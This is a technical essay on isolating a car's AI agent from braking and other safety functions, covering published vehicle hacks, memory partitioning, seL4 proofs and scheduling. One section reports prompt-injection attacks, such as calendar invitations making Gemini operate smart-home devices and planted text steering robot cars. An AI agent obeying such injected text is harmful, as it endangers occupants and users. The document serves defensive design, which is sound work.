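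But the CAN processor had to read each request from the main chip before deciding what to do with it, and one of the programs that read these requests had a flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-32058 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classes it as a buffer overflow, an error in which a program copies data into a fixed space without checking that it fits, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker who controlled the main chip could use the flaw to run code on the CAN processor and then send any message on the connected bus. The allow-list could not stop this, because it was software on the processor that the attacker now controlled. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32058* (2026) rates this flaw 9.3 out of 10, higher than the 8.8 for the Bluetooth flaw that let the researchers in.

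A processor that guards a boundary must handle data from the untrusted side, but its designers can keep that data simple and the code that reads it short. The Leaf's CAN processor accepted many kinds of request, and Evdokimov and Motspan considered the resulting number of places to look for mistakes "huge". The direct fix is to reject any request longer than the space reserved for it. A more general fix is to remove every kind of request that the infotainment system doesn't need.

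A Mazda infotainment unit had a similar layout and a cruder weakness. *Multiple Vulnerabilities in the Mazda In-Vehicle Infotainment (IVI) System* (Janushkevich, 2024) describes a unit from cars such as the Mazda 3 of model years 2014 to 2021. An attacker with brief access to the cabin could compromise it through its USB port. The unit's CAN processor, which engineers would expect to contain such an attack, accepted altered firmware, as the Jeep's did. Janushkevich did not investigate what an attacker could then control in the car. Mazda had not repaired the flaws when the article appeared.

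A programming language that prevents memory errors would probably have stopped the flaw in the Leaf's CAN processor. Janushkevich points out that it would not have protected the Mazda, whose weaknesses included missing checks on user input and a design that didn't require signed firmware. A supplier's assurance that its boundary software is memory-safe therefore covers only one of the ways these boundaries failed.

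### What the Leaf's gateway still filtered

Control of the CAN processor gave the researchers direct access only to the infotainment unit's bus. The gateway between that bus and the rest of the car still rejected most identifiers. Evdokimov and Motspan list the identifiers that the gateway let through from that bus to each of five others.

| Destination bus | Individually listed identifiers let through | Diagnostic identifiers let through |
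|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 9 | 256 |
| Driver assistance | 5 | 256 |
| Chassis | 4 | 256 |
| ITS (intelligent transport systems) | 5 | 256 |
| Diagnostic | 0 | 0 |

Of the 2,048 possible identifiers for a standard CAN message, the gateway blocked about 87 percent on each of the first four buses and all of them on the diagnostic bus. But the 256 diagnostic identifiers it let through on the first four buses included some that the researchers could use to operate parts of the car. The share of identifiers that a gateway blocks is therefore a poor measure of its strength. An assessor needs to know what each permitted message can make its receiver do.

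The presentation does not explain why the gateway let the diagnostic range through. Checkoway and colleagues observed in 2011 that carmakers connect media systems to the CAN bus partly to give all ECUs a common path for updates, and Nissan may have had a similar reason with the Leaf. If so, the gateway could let the diagnostic range through only during an authorized workshop session.

Through the permitted range, the researchers folded the mirrors, locked and unlocked the doors, sounded the horn, and operated the wipers and lights. They also turned the steering wheel through the driver-assistance computer. *Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf's Steering Remotely* (Glon, 2025) describes a demonstration in which one researcher turned the wheel from a laptop while two others rode in the car. The steering attack worked even when the car was moving. The Leaf therefore lacked an effective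 last check like the one that limited the Jeep attack, at least for steering.

Press reports conflict about the brakes. Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) reports that the attack did not reach the throttle or brakes, while TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* lists braking among the functions the researchers controlled. The researchers' slides list no brake command, which supports the first account. This does not show that the gateway protected the brakes, because it passed the full diagnostic range to the chassis bus, where carmakers usually connect the brake controller. The controller may have rejected brake commands, or the researchers may not have tried them.

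### Who repaired the Leaf

PCAutomotive reported the flaws to Nissan in August 2023, and the two discussed their severity until December. Nissan confirmed the flaws in January 2024 and began planning repairs. When the researchers contacted Bosch in September 2024, Bosch replied that Nissan had told it nothing about them. The US database published its entry on the CAN processor flaw in February 2026, two and a half years after the first report. The researchers also list the gateway's weak filtering among their findings, but it has no official vulnerability number, so anyone who checks only the official records would miss that half of the boundary failure.

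It is unclear whether Nissan or Bosch has repaired the cars. Nissan told SecurityWeek that it would not disclose specific countermeasures. Positive Technologies' vulnerability record, *PT-2025-20888 · Bosch · Infotainment System Ecu*, lists no known version that fixes the CAN processor flaw. TechSpot considered the danger relatively low, partly because the attack was restricted to the 2020 Leaf and partly because Nissan had time to update the firmware. The evidence does not establish that restriction. The NVD entry describes a Bosch infotainment unit and adds only that researchers first identified the flaw on the Leaf, so other cars may also have it.

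These delays matter for a car with an AI agent because its software may come from even more companies. One firm might supply the language model, another the voice software, a third the hypervisor and a fourth the infotainment unit. A carmaker needs to know in advance which supplier will fix a flaw at the boundary between two suppliers' products, and how that supplier will hear about it.

### An attack that stopped at the gateway

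In *The Connected Car* (2018), Keuper and Alkemade describe compromising the infotainment systems of a Volkswagen Golf GTE and an Audi A3 e-tron. They could control the screen, speakers and microphone, and send any message on the infotainment system's own CAN bus. They did not reach the brakes or any other safety function, because a separate gateway kept that bus apart from the others. They found no way to change what the gateway allowed from the infotainment system.

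Keuper and Alkemade deliberately stopped before testing the gateway. Their work is good evidence that fully compromising the infotainment system did not automatically give an attacker control of those cars, but it does not show that the gateway would have withstood a determined attack. In cars built from mid-2016, Volkswagen closed the open network interface they had used.

An attacker who compromises the infotainment system can sometimes use its existing permissions instead of breaking through another boundary. *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* (Laskov, 2026) summarizes research by Xu, Meng, Chen and Zhu on three Chinese models. The researchers manipulated driver-assistance functions by compromising only the infotainment operating system. Infotainment software often has permission to change driver-assistance settings because drivers commonly change them on the car's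 screen. If the attack used that permission, the car would have needed a check on the commands themselves, and a stronger gateway or CAN processor would not have helped.

### From separate chips to a shared one

Separate chips did provide some protection in these attacks. None of the attackers used the infotainment chip to overwrite the brake computer's memory directly or take its processor time. They had to send messages, which gateways and receiving ECUs had a chance to block. On a shared chip, a hypervisor has to replace that physical barrier, and attackers can still try to send harmful messages.

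Some component must still carry the agent's requests from its virtual machine to the CAN bus, whether it is an external CAN processor, a program in another partition or the safety island. It has the same job as the Leaf's CAN processor and can fail in the same way, but how bad the failure is depends on where the component runs. If it shares a partition with the braking function, an attacker who takes it over also gains access to the braking function's memory, which the Leaf attack never provided. It is safer to give this component a small partition of its own and let the braking function reach the brakes by a separate path.

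An attack on a shared chip could also take fewer steps. In the Leaf, the researchers had to get from the Bluetooth software to the CAN processor and then send messages through the gateway to the driver-assistance computer. On a shared chip, a hypervisor flaw could let an attacker move from the infotainment virtual machine straight into the braking partition, without sending any CAN messages that a gateway could reject. But a small hypervisor with few functions may have fewer flaws than the firmware of an ordinary CAN processor. The published car attacks hardly test hypervisors, so they don't show which barrier is stronger.

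The nearest evidence comes from a different boundary inside a single chip. TechNadu's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Connected Car Modems Expose Critical Vehicle Security Risks* describes an attack on an SoC that combines a cellular modem with the infotainment application processor. An attacker who compromised the modem could go on to control the head unit, the part of the infotainment system behind the screen. The attack shows that a boundary within one chip can also fail, although the report covers control of the head unit, not of the brakes.

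Researchers carried out all the vehicle takeovers described here, usually on cars or parts they had bought. But criminals have also compromised head units, so carmakers cannot treat such attacks as only a research concern. ThaiCERT's *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (August 2026) summarized a report by the security company Kaspersky on malware that arrived through a head-unit update mechanism, the first documented case of its kind. The malware's main purposes were advertising fraud and routing other people's internet traffic through the infected devices. Its operators were not trying to control vehicles, so the case does not show whether the barriers between the head unit and the brakes would hold.

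### AI agents as the route

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an attacker using an AI agent to reach the safety functions of a production car. This is only mildly reassuring, because agents that can call driving-related tools are new and few cars have them.

In the closest experiment, the model did the driving itself. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes research led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie in which text placed in a machine's surroundings changed its decisions. According to The Drive's *Research shows how self driving AI can be hijacked*, the team used simulations and a miniature robotic car. They showed that prompt injection can work through a camera, but did not test whether a cabin assistant could pass a harmful command to a separate braking system.

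Prompt injection has already worked against assistants that people use every day. *Invitation Is All You Need! (2025)* reports attacks in which instructions hidden in calendar invitations led Google's Gemini assistant to operate smart-home devices. *Invisible Commands, Real Consequences*, a blog post by the vehicle-security company VicOne, describes a hypothetical equivalent in a car with an assistant that can read messages aloud. The smart-home attacks make that scenario plausible.

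An agent would change the first step of the attacks on infotainment systems. The Leaf researchers needed a programming error in the Bluetooth software before they could influence anything inside the car. Prompt injection needs no such error, but it would give the attacker only the agent's permissions. The attacker could reach the brakes only if the agent had a tool that affects them or if the boundary also had a flaw.

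## Keeping the agent out of other partitions' memory and devices

Spatial partitioning must prevent the agent from accessing the braking function's memory and devices, even if an attacker takes over both the agent and the operating system it runs on.

### One memory access, step by step

The processor uses tables to translate the addresses a program uses into physical memory addresses. These tables divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. *Learn the architecture* (2022), a guide from Arm, which designs the processors in many car chips, describes two tables for a program in a virtual machine. The operating system controls the first and the hypervisor controls the second.

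In the illustrative car, the agent runs under Linux in a virtual machine. Suppose the hypervisor has given this machine 8 gigabytes of memory, or about two million pages, starting at real page 500,000. The obstacle list that the braking function reads is in real page 900. The agent now writes to page 70 of its own memory.

1. The processor looks up page 70 in Linux's table and finds page 900, which Linux treats as a real page.
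2. The processor looks up page 900 in the hypervisor's table, finds real page 500,900 and checks that the agent's virtual machine may write there.
3. The processor writes the data to real page 500,900.

An attacker who controls Linux can put any number in the first table, but none will lead to the obstacle list, because nothing in the hypervisor's table for the agent points to it. The number 900 still leads to real page 500,900, so knowing where the obstacle list is doesn't help the attacker. The number 3,000,000 has no entry in the hypervisor's table, so the processor stops the instruction and transfers control to the hypervisor, which can report an error to Linux or shut the virtual machine down.

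Both tables also hold permissions, and the processor applies the stricter of the two. If the hypervisor marks a page of vehicle data as read-only, Linux cannot make it writable. The processor caches recent translations to save time and labels each with its virtual machine's number, so that one virtual machine cannot use another's translations.

The same tables control access to devices, because software operates most devices by reading and writing special addresses. The hypervisor gives a virtual machine a real device by adding that device's addresses to the second table. It leaves the addresses of the controller that carries braking commands out of the agent's second table.

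A hypervisor can also offer a virtual device, which exists only in software. Each time the virtual machine uses the device's addresses, the processor stops the instruction and the hypervisor carries out the request. Several virtual machines can share a real device this way, but Arm warns that emulating hardware such as a network card is slow. The hypervisor can also intercept attempts to change processor settings, such as power controls, that would affect other virtual machines.

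### Devices that bypass the processor

Graphics processors, network cards and AI accelerators can read and write memory without involving the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices*, part of the documentation for an operating system used in cars, explains that the processor's tables cannot control these accesses. If an agent's model runs on an accelerator, the two tables don't check most of the agent's memory traffic, because the accelerator fetches the model's parameters, roughly 80 gigabytes a second.

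Suppose the example car has no other check on the accelerator. Linux instructs the accelerator to store a result in page 900, using Linux's own page numbering. The accelerator uses real page numbers, so it writes to real page 900 and overwrites the obstacle list. Both tables are correct, the driver has no bug and nobody has attacked the car, but the braking function now has false data and the hypervisor receives no warning.

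Engineers would probably notice that mistake early, because the accelerator would never work properly. If they gave Linux the real page numbers but still left out the check, the error would be harder to notice because the accelerator would pass ordinary tests. One wrong number from a faulty or compromised driver could still let the accelerator reach any page on the chip.

The usual remedy is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which Arm calls an SMMU. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025), a study of these units in mixed-criticality systems, explains that the IOMMU intercepts each address a device sends and looks it up in tables that also hold access rules. The hypervisor can give the accelerator the same view of memory as the agent's virtual machine. Page 900 then maps to real page 500,900 for both, and the accelerator cannot reach the obstacle list. These lookups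 can add delays.

An IOMMU can give devices different permissions only if it can distinguish them. QNX warns that some boards have too few identifiers, so several devices must share one, and that on some Arm boards its software cannot identify individual devices on the PCI connection. If the agent's network card shared an identifier with the camera interface, the hypervisor would have to let the network card write wherever the camera interface can write. Because the presence of an IOMMU is not enough to show isolation, an assessor should ask for a list of every device that can access memory directly, with its identifier and permitted pages.

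Bus firewalls check requests at the destination, in front of the memory or device that needs protection. Texas Instruments, which builds them into its Jacinto chips, explains that a firewall compares a request's address and attributes, such as read or write, with the firewall's settings and allows or blocks the request. A firewall can therefore stop a request from a device that engineers forgot to put behind the IOMMU.

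The braking function's own requests also pass through such a firewall, so the firewall's delay has to be predictable. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026) compared two kinds of checker on a system built around CVA6, an open-source processor. One kind, IOPMP, checks requests against rules for address ranges, while the other checks a label showing each request's "world", or compartment. The world-based checkers had low, predictable delays and scaled predictably as the system grew. This is encouraging for future chips, although the test used a research system rather than a commercial car chip.

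### Containers and virtual machines

Containers are groups of programs that share one Linux kernel, which limits what each group can see and use. CentOS's *Mixed criticality concepts and design* describes how Red Hat's Linux for cars uses them. QM software runs in a "QM partition", which has its own file tree and copies of the programs that start services and manage containers. SELinux, part of the Linux kernel, labels each process and applies rules based on the labels. Processes inside the QM partition cannot see or disturb those outside it, while safety processes outside can watch and stop those inside. If memory runs short, the kernel can shut down the whole QM partition.

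The CentOS page claims that containers "fully isolate" an application, but Hayton, in *Different strategies for Mixed Criticality*, says that containers are for managing software and that an attack on one process can still affect every other process on the same host. They disagree about how far to trust the kernel. Without a hypervisor, there is no second page table, and the kernel that handles the agent's requests also controls the first. In slides about qualifying Linux for safety, NVIDIA (2025) lists its single address space and limited fault isolation among the difficulties. A bug in a graphics driver inside the kernel could therefore overwrite the braking function's data.

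Containers isolate software only if all the kernel code in use, including the drivers, is correct. Red Hat's diagrams place an ASIL D application in a separate virtual machine with its own operating system, beside the Linux machine that holds the containers. It is sensible not to rely on containers to protect applications at that level, whatever a certifier might accept at lower levels.

If the agent runs in its own virtual machine, its Linux can fail completely without giving it access to the braking function's memory. This isolation depends on the hypervisor being correct, and some hypervisors also depend on other software. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023) compares four open-source systems that can divide the hardware in advance. Jailhouse relies on Linux to start the chip and install the hypervisor, so that copy of Linux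 has to behave correctly until the hypervisor takes control. Xen can use a privileged virtual machine, called Dom0, to manage the others, but a newer arrangement starts every machine directly and needs no Dom0. Bao is a thin layer of code that does little except divide the hardware. The fourth system uses the seL4 kernel.

Hayton calls hypervisors the accepted "best option" for strong isolation. Hypervisors that also permanently assign cores provide stronger isolation, with some loss of overall performance.

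The hypervisor's configuration must also be correct. NVIDIA's *Foundation Virtualization Stack*, which covers an older version of its car software, describes a table that defines the partitions and is in the same file as the hypervisor. If that table assigns the agent the wrong device, even a hypervisor with no bugs will let the agent use it. An assessor should check the table in the exact software version the car will run.

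The supplier's software may not support the planned division. NVIDIA's *Virtualization Concepts*, which documents a newer version, warns that this version does not support multiple guest operating systems and that users can run QNX or Linux but not both. A carmaker that wants Linux for the agent and QNX for braking would need a different arrangement with that version.

### Rushby's separation kernel

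*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) proposed a small "separation kernel" whose only task is to make one computer indistinguishable, for the programs running on it, from several separate computers connected only by the communication lines the designer has chosen. If it succeeds, the shared computer is as secure as the separate ones would be.

The kernel does not check whether messages are acceptable. Rushby's example was an encryption device in which a large, untrusted program had to send some unencrypted data past the encryption unit. A small "censor" on that path checked that only legitimate data went through. The designers had to verify the censor but not the program, because the kernel gave the program no other way around the encryption unit. A car could put a similar checker between the agent and the vehicle's controls.

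Rushby also gave a precise test of separation. Let A(s) be everything the agent's partition can see when the whole machine is in state s, and let B(s) be everything the braking partition can see. When the machine carries out an instruction for the agent and moves from state s to state s′, both of these must be true:

- A(s′) = f(A(s)), where f is the effect the instruction would have on a separate machine belonging to the agent.
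- B(s′) = B(s).

The first condition means the agent's result depends only on the contents of its own partition. The second means the instruction changes nothing visible to the braking function. Rushby applied the second condition to devices too, so an accelerator working for the agent must also leave B(s) unchanged. The unchecked accelerator that overwrote the obstacle list violated this condition.

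Partitions often need to communicate, which seems to break the second condition. Rushby "cut" the permitted channel on paper by replacing the shared memory with two unconnected copies, one for each partition. If the partitions are then completely isolated, they had no other channel.

One early separation kernel, the Secure User Environment, ran on a PDP-11 minicomputer and needed only about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. It gave each partition fixed memory and devices, and its designers banned DMA. A carmaker can hardly ban DMA if the agent's model runs on an accelerator. The kernel also let each partition run until it yielded the processor, which would be unacceptable for emergency braking.

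Like a hypervisor, a modern separation kernel depends on its own code, the hardware and the configuration. But it has less code, and can be small enough to prove correct mathematically.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is an open-source microkernel, a small kernel that leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Engineers can use it as a separation kernel or as the core of a hypervisor. According to the seL4 project, a computer-checked proof shows that about 10,000 lines of its code do exactly what their specification requires. This rules out buffer overflows in that code, the kind of error that defeated the Nissan Leaf's CAN processor.

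Further security proofs show that a program cannot change data without permission (integrity), interfere with other programs' access to resources (availability) or learn information without permission (confidentiality). These guarantees apply only if the system's designer sets the permissions correctly. They would not hold, for example, if the designer gave two programs that are meant to be isolated write access to each other's memory.

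The proofs also depend on the hardware. The table combines the list in seL4's *Verified Configurations* with the seL4 project's later announcement that the company Proofcraft had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm.

| Hardware | Hypervisor mode | Completed proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (i.MX 6) | No | Correct C code and machine code, integrity, confidentiality, system setup |
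| 32-bit Arm (Tegra TK1, Exynos 5) | Yes | Correct C code |
| 64-bit Arm (Tegra X2) | Yes | Correct C code, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V (HiFive) | No | Correct C code, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Correct C code |

The 64-bit Arm version comes closest to what the illustrative car needs, because it can run the agent's Linux in a virtual machine. But the proofs do not cover a single seL4 kernel that manages several cores, and a car's SoC has many. seL4 also has a separate mixed-criticality version that controls processor time better. The seL4 project reports that Proofcraft has proved this version's code correct on RISC-V, but the Arm proof is still in progress.

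seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else has to be right. The proofs take for granted the hardware, about 340 lines of low-level Arm code, roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the management of caches and stored address translations. They also assume that DMA devices are absent or do not misbehave. To satisfy that assumption, the developers call for formal verification of the drivers for such devices.

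This assumption is the most troublesome for an AI agent. A carmaker is unlikely to verify the driver of a commercial AI accelerator, so it would have to rely on an IOMMU, which none of the verified versions covers. Engineers also have to make sure the IOMMU is switched on. *Microkit Release 2.3.0* reports that Microkit, a toolkit for building seL4 systems, now enables the IOMMU by default on 64-bit x86 chips, where seL4 had previously disabled it.

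According to seL4's release notes (2026), the developers fixed two defects in July that had affected even verified versions. Both were in code that the proofs had assumed to be correct. On 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode, a program with certain permissions could crash the whole system through a cache operation. On Arm chips in hypervisor mode, the kernel did not properly save one register when it switched between programs, so one guest operating system could overwrite a value that another was about to read. This was a small violation of Rushby's second condition.

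The next release fixed more problems outside the proofs, and the developers thanked Anthropic for reporting several of them. The project says nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the first proof was completed in 2009. That is strong evidence for the kernel, but an assessor should spend most of their time on the assumptions, starting with the accelerator.

### Safety islands

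A safety island depends least on the software in the rest of the chip. In Texas Instruments' Jacinto chips, the island has its own clock, power, reset and devices, so it can keep running safety functions while the main part of the chip crashes, hangs or restarts. Circuits that the company calls isolation gaskets protect the island's connections to resources it shares with the rest of the chip.

The island's program, its firewall settings and the code that loads both at start-up all have to be correct. If several programs share the island, its operating system has to separate them too. AUTOSAR's memory partitioning can protect device addresses as well as data, and can prevent programs in the processor's restricted mode from changing the processor's configuration.

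The hypervisor and Linux can fail without stopping the island, as long as neither can replace the island's program or change its firewall. The Jeep's CAN processor had no such protection for its firmware. An assessor should find out who can update the island and whether it checks a signature before accepting an update.

### Services that partitions share

Even perfect memory separation does not help if the braking function has to wait for the agent's partition. This can happen through shared services such as storage, graphics and the display. Qualcomm says, for example, that its cockpit software runs the instrument cluster and the infotainment system in virtual machines that can share content and data.

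A trusted execution environment can hide such a dependence. The environment is a small, security-focused operating system that runs beside the ordinary one and keeps secrets such as encryption keys. Hayton, who works for Trustonic, a maker of these environments, says they isolate secrets well but usually depend on the ordinary operating system for storage and network access.

Suppose the braking function relies on the trusted environment to check a signature on its settings when the car starts. The environment needs a key from storage, and the storage driver runs in the agent's virtual machine. If that machine has crashed, the braking function waits indefinitely, even though no program has touched forbidden memory. Trusted programs may also compete for resources, so a request from the agent could delay one from the braking function.

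Hayton describes three repairs. A second hypervisor could give each virtual machine its own trusted environment, but Hayton considers this very heavyweight. Engineers could instead divide one trusted environment into containers and spread its support services among the virtual machines. In practice, they commonly put the support services in the virtual machine with the most critical software.

That last choice reverses the dependence, so the agent relies on the safety software. ISO 26262 allows this, but the safety partition then has to handle the agent's requests, which could number in the thousands. Putting the support services in their own small partition looks safer, if the chip's software allows it.

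NVIDIA's *Foundation Services Stack* describes a similar approach in an older version of the company's car software, which has separate components for storage sharing, graphics and computation, video coding, and the display, cameras and audio. A crash in the agent's Linux need not stop any of them. But every partition that uses a component depends on it, so any component the braking function needs has to meet the braking function's ASIL. Having the braking function use as few of these components as possible is cheaper than bringing more of them up to that level.

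### Who owns what in the illustrative car

The example car can follow these rules with the division below. Obstacle recognition has its own partition, and a small messaging partition carries the agent's requests to the rest of the car.

| Memory or device | Owner | What others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Braking program and its data | Braking partition | Nothing |
| Obstacle list | Recognition partition | Braking partition may read |
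| Cameras and radar | Recognition partition | Nothing |
| Connection to the brake ECU | Braking partition | Nothing |
| Agent's Linux, programs and model | Agent's virtual machine | Accelerator may use them for the agent's jobs |
| Request buffer | Agent's virtual machine | Messaging partition may read |
| CAN controller for other messages | Messaging partition | Nothing |
| AI accelerator | Accelerator service | Agent and recognition partition may submit jobs |
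| Storage and display | Service partitions | Agent may send requests |

The accelerator is the hardest entry to get right, because both the agent and obstacle recognition use it. It needs a separate identifier for each, so that the IOMMU can apply different permissions to their jobs. With a single identifier, the IOMMU would have to allow everything either one needs, and one of the agent's jobs could overwrite the obstacle list. In that case, the accelerator service could change the permissions between jobs, or the carmaker could give the agent a different accelerator.

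The last row omits the braking partition because that partition should load everything it needs before the agent starts. An assessor can test this by running the braking function twice, once without starting the agent's virtual machine and once halting the virtual machine while the function is running. If braking stalls in either test, it depends on something missing from the table.

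## Guaranteeing processor time to the safety function

The braking function must run on time as well as have its memory protected. A processor core runs one program at a time, chosen by the scheduler, which is part of the operating system or hypervisor. Temporal partitioning restricts the scheduler's choice, and is easiest to understand on a single core.

### A fixed, repeating schedule

ARINC 653, an avionics standard first published in 1996, divides time into a repeating cycle, the "major time frame", and gives each partition one or more fixed windows in it. *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations* (Krodel, 2004), a research report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how operating systems enforce the windows. A timer interrupts the core when a window ends, and the operating system switches to the next partition. Any unfinished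 work waits for its partition's next window. Programs cannot adjust the clock, because doing so could give their partition extra time.

Suppose the illustrative car runs all its software on one core, in a cycle of 20 milliseconds.

| Time in the cycle | Partition |
|---|---|
| 0–4 ms | Braking |
| 4–16 ms | Agent |
| 16–20 ms | Other software |

If the agent enters an endless loop at 10 ms, it still loses the core at 16 ms, and braking starts on time at 20 ms. This holds however long the answer is, and even if an attacker controls everything in the agent's partition.

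The drawback is that new sensor readings may have to wait. The braking function reads its inputs at the start of its window, so a reading that arrives just afterwards waits almost 20 ms for the next window. Processing takes another 4 ms, so the car handles the reading within 24 ms. At 100 km/h, it travels 67 centimetres in that time. A 4 ms window every 10 ms cuts the delay to 14 ms, or 39 centimetres, but uses 40% of the core instead of 20%. If the extra time comes out of the agent's 12 ms, the agent loses a third of it.

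Splitting the original 4 ms into two 2 ms windows, starting 10 ms apart, would take no extra processor time but would lengthen the delay. The computation that uses the late reading would start at 20 ms, pause at 22 ms and finish at 32 ms.

Fixed windows also waste processor time and can delay the handling of events. In *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors*, Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) worked out by hand how the Xen hypervisor's ARINC 653 scheduler would run four programs in a 10 ms cycle. In their example, a real-time program finished 1 ms before its window ended, and the core then sat idle although the other three programs were ready. An event that arrived just as the window for handling it closed waited 8 ms.

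In return, each partition's processor time does not depend on what the others do. Krodel notes that this can make recertification cheaper when a change stays within one partition and does not alter the schedule. A carmaker could then update the agent often without repeating the whole timing analysis for the brakes.

### What a fixed schedule misses

Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, points out that ARINC 653 itself states that compliance does not assure robust partitioning. Aircraft makers therefore need further evidence for approval. Rapita gives the example of a partition that starts a direct memory transfer near the end of its window. The transfer continues into the next window and competes for memory with the partition now running. The agent creates the same problem when it gives the AI accelerator a long job, because the accelerator keeps running after the agent loses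 the core.

Partitions on one core also share its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Krodel describes four partitions that each run for 25 ms in a 100 ms cycle. The fourth normally finishes on time because the other three use little of the cache. If the third suddenly processes a lot of data, it displaces the fourth's data from the cache, and the fourth may have to fetch so much from the slower main memory that it misses its deadline.

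The operating system can empty the cache at each switch, so that every partition starts under the same conditions. Engineers have to include the time this takes in the schedule. An assessor can also test the worst case by having the preceding partition empty the cache. Since these remedies are well known, Rapita's view that partitioning a single core is "largely a solved problem" seems fair.

### Priorities and the response-time formula

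Many car computers use priorities instead of fixed windows. The core always runs the most urgent task that is ready, interrupting a less urgent one if necessary. A new sensor reading can therefore start the braking function immediately.

Engineers calculate the longest delay with this formula:

R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tj⌉ × Cj

R is the task's worst-case response time, from the moment it becomes ready until it finishes. C is its worst-case execution time, the most processor time it can need on the given hardware. The sum covers every higher-priority task j, which runs for up to Cj each time and starts at most once every Tj. The half-brackets mean "round up", so ⌈R / Tj⌉ is the most times task j can start within R. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the tasks become ready at once.

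R is on both sides of the equation, so engineers start with R = C and repeat the calculation until R stops changing. Suppose the braking task takes 4 ms, and the only higher-priority task, which reads the wheel speeds, takes 1 ms every 5 ms.

1. With R = 4, 4/5 rounds up to 1, so the new R is 4 + 1 × 1 = 5 ms.
2. With R = 5, 5/5 is exactly 1, so R is again 5 ms.

The braking function finishes within 5 ms if each reading starts it, compared with 24 ms under the fixed schedule. If a timer starts it every 20 ms instead, a reading that just misses the start could still wait 20 ms and take another 5 ms to process.

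The agent does not appear in the formula if it has lower priority than braking. It can run for as long as the core is free, and braking interrupts it when necessary. This uses the core much better than fixed windows do.

But the result can be sensitive to small errors. If braking takes 4.1 ms instead of 4, the wheel-speed task starts a second time before braking finishes, and R rises from 5 to 6.1 ms. If the wheel-speed task gets stuck in a loop, braking never runs. Even a lower-priority task can delay braking by locking something it needs or by blocking interrupts. If the agent's software could block braking this way for 2 ms, R would rise from 5 to 8 ms. Every task that can delay braking therefore needs an enforced limit on how long it can do so.

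### Processor budgets

A budget limits how much processor time a partition gets without fixing when the partition runs. For example, the agent might get 12 ms in every 20 ms period. Once it has used that time, the scheduler suspends it until the next period. Mignerey and colleagues list several systems with budgets, including Xen's RTDS scheduler, a scheduling class in Linux and the mixed-criticality version of seL4.

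Budgets protect the braking function only if they all fit within the scheduling period. Budgets of 4, 12 and 4 ms exactly fill a 20 ms period. If an engineer raises the agent's budget from 12 to 14 ms and changes nothing else, the budgets total 22 ms. The scheduler should reject that setting, but many schedulers do not check the total. Mignerey and colleagues examined ten scheduling methods in four open-source hypervisors and found such a check in only two, Xen's ARINC 653 and RTDS schedulers. Xen's developers added the RTDS check in September 2026, so the July release does not include it.

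Schedulers designed for fairness can be unsuitable for safety. Xen's Credit scheduler temporarily raises the priority of a program that wakes up to handle an event, if the program has not used up its share of time. In the example with four programs, this cut the longest wait for an event from 8 ms to 1 ms. But the scheduler raises the priority regardless of how critical the program is, so an agent that wakes for each network message could interrupt braking.

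The survey left out closed-source products such as the QNX hypervisor, so carmakers that use them have to get the same information from the supplier. They should also ask about the code itself, because Mignerey and colleagues found differences between code and documentation. The priority scheduler in the ACRN hypervisor, for example, has only two priority levels.

### Vestal's two time estimates

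Engineers rarely know a task's exact worst-case execution time, so they use an estimate with a margin. *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) starts from the conjecture that the estimate grows with the confidence engineers need in it. They might use the longest time seen in ordinary tests for a minor task, but might trace paths through the code and count processor cycles for the most critical tasks.

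Planning for the most pessimistic estimate of how long every task will run leaves much of the processor unused. Vestal, who worked at the aerospace company Honeywell, gave each task several estimates at different levels of confidence. To check whether a task meets its deadline, the method takes the level of confidence that task requires and uses the estimates at that level for all tasks. A check on braking would use pessimistic estimates for every task, while a check on the music player would use ordinary estimates, even for braking.

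Vestal tried this on data from three aircraft systems. Compared with conventional analysis, the best version of the method allowed 11, 42 and 59 percent more work on the same processors. For the two larger gains, the scheduler also had to run long critical tasks in shorter slices. Vestal called the results suggestive rather than conclusive, partly because the data had not been collected for this purpose. The data offer little support for the conjecture itself. In the workload Vestal printed in full, the time limits exceeded the longest measured times by an average of 17 percent for the most critical tasks and 18 percent for the least critical.

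Baruah and others added the step of dropping less critical work after the 2007 paper, according to *Mixed Criticality Systems*, a review of the field (Burns and Davis, 2022). *Towards A More Practical Model for Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Baruah) describes the version that became standard. Each critical task has an ordinary and a pessimistic estimate of its running time. If a critical task reaches its ordinary estimate without finishing, the scheduler abandons all the less critical tasks, and the critical ones can then run up to their pessimistic estimates.

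Suppose the agent uses its 12 ms per cycle to process sound from the microphone, 3 ms at a time, every 5 ms. Engineers usually give tasks with short deadlines higher priority, so the sound task would run ahead of braking. Braking's running time has an ordinary estimate of 4 ms and a pessimistic estimate of 9 ms, and its deadline is 20 ms. Assume no other software runs on the core.

| Time braking needs | What happens to the sound task | When braking finishes |
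|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | It continues | 10 ms |
| 9 ms | It continues | 24 ms, after the deadline |
| 9 ms | The scheduler drops it once braking has run for 4 ms | 15 ms |

In the last case, the braking task has used its ordinary 4 ms by the 10 ms mark but has not finished. The scheduler drops the sound task, and the braking task runs alone on the core for its remaining 5 ms of work.

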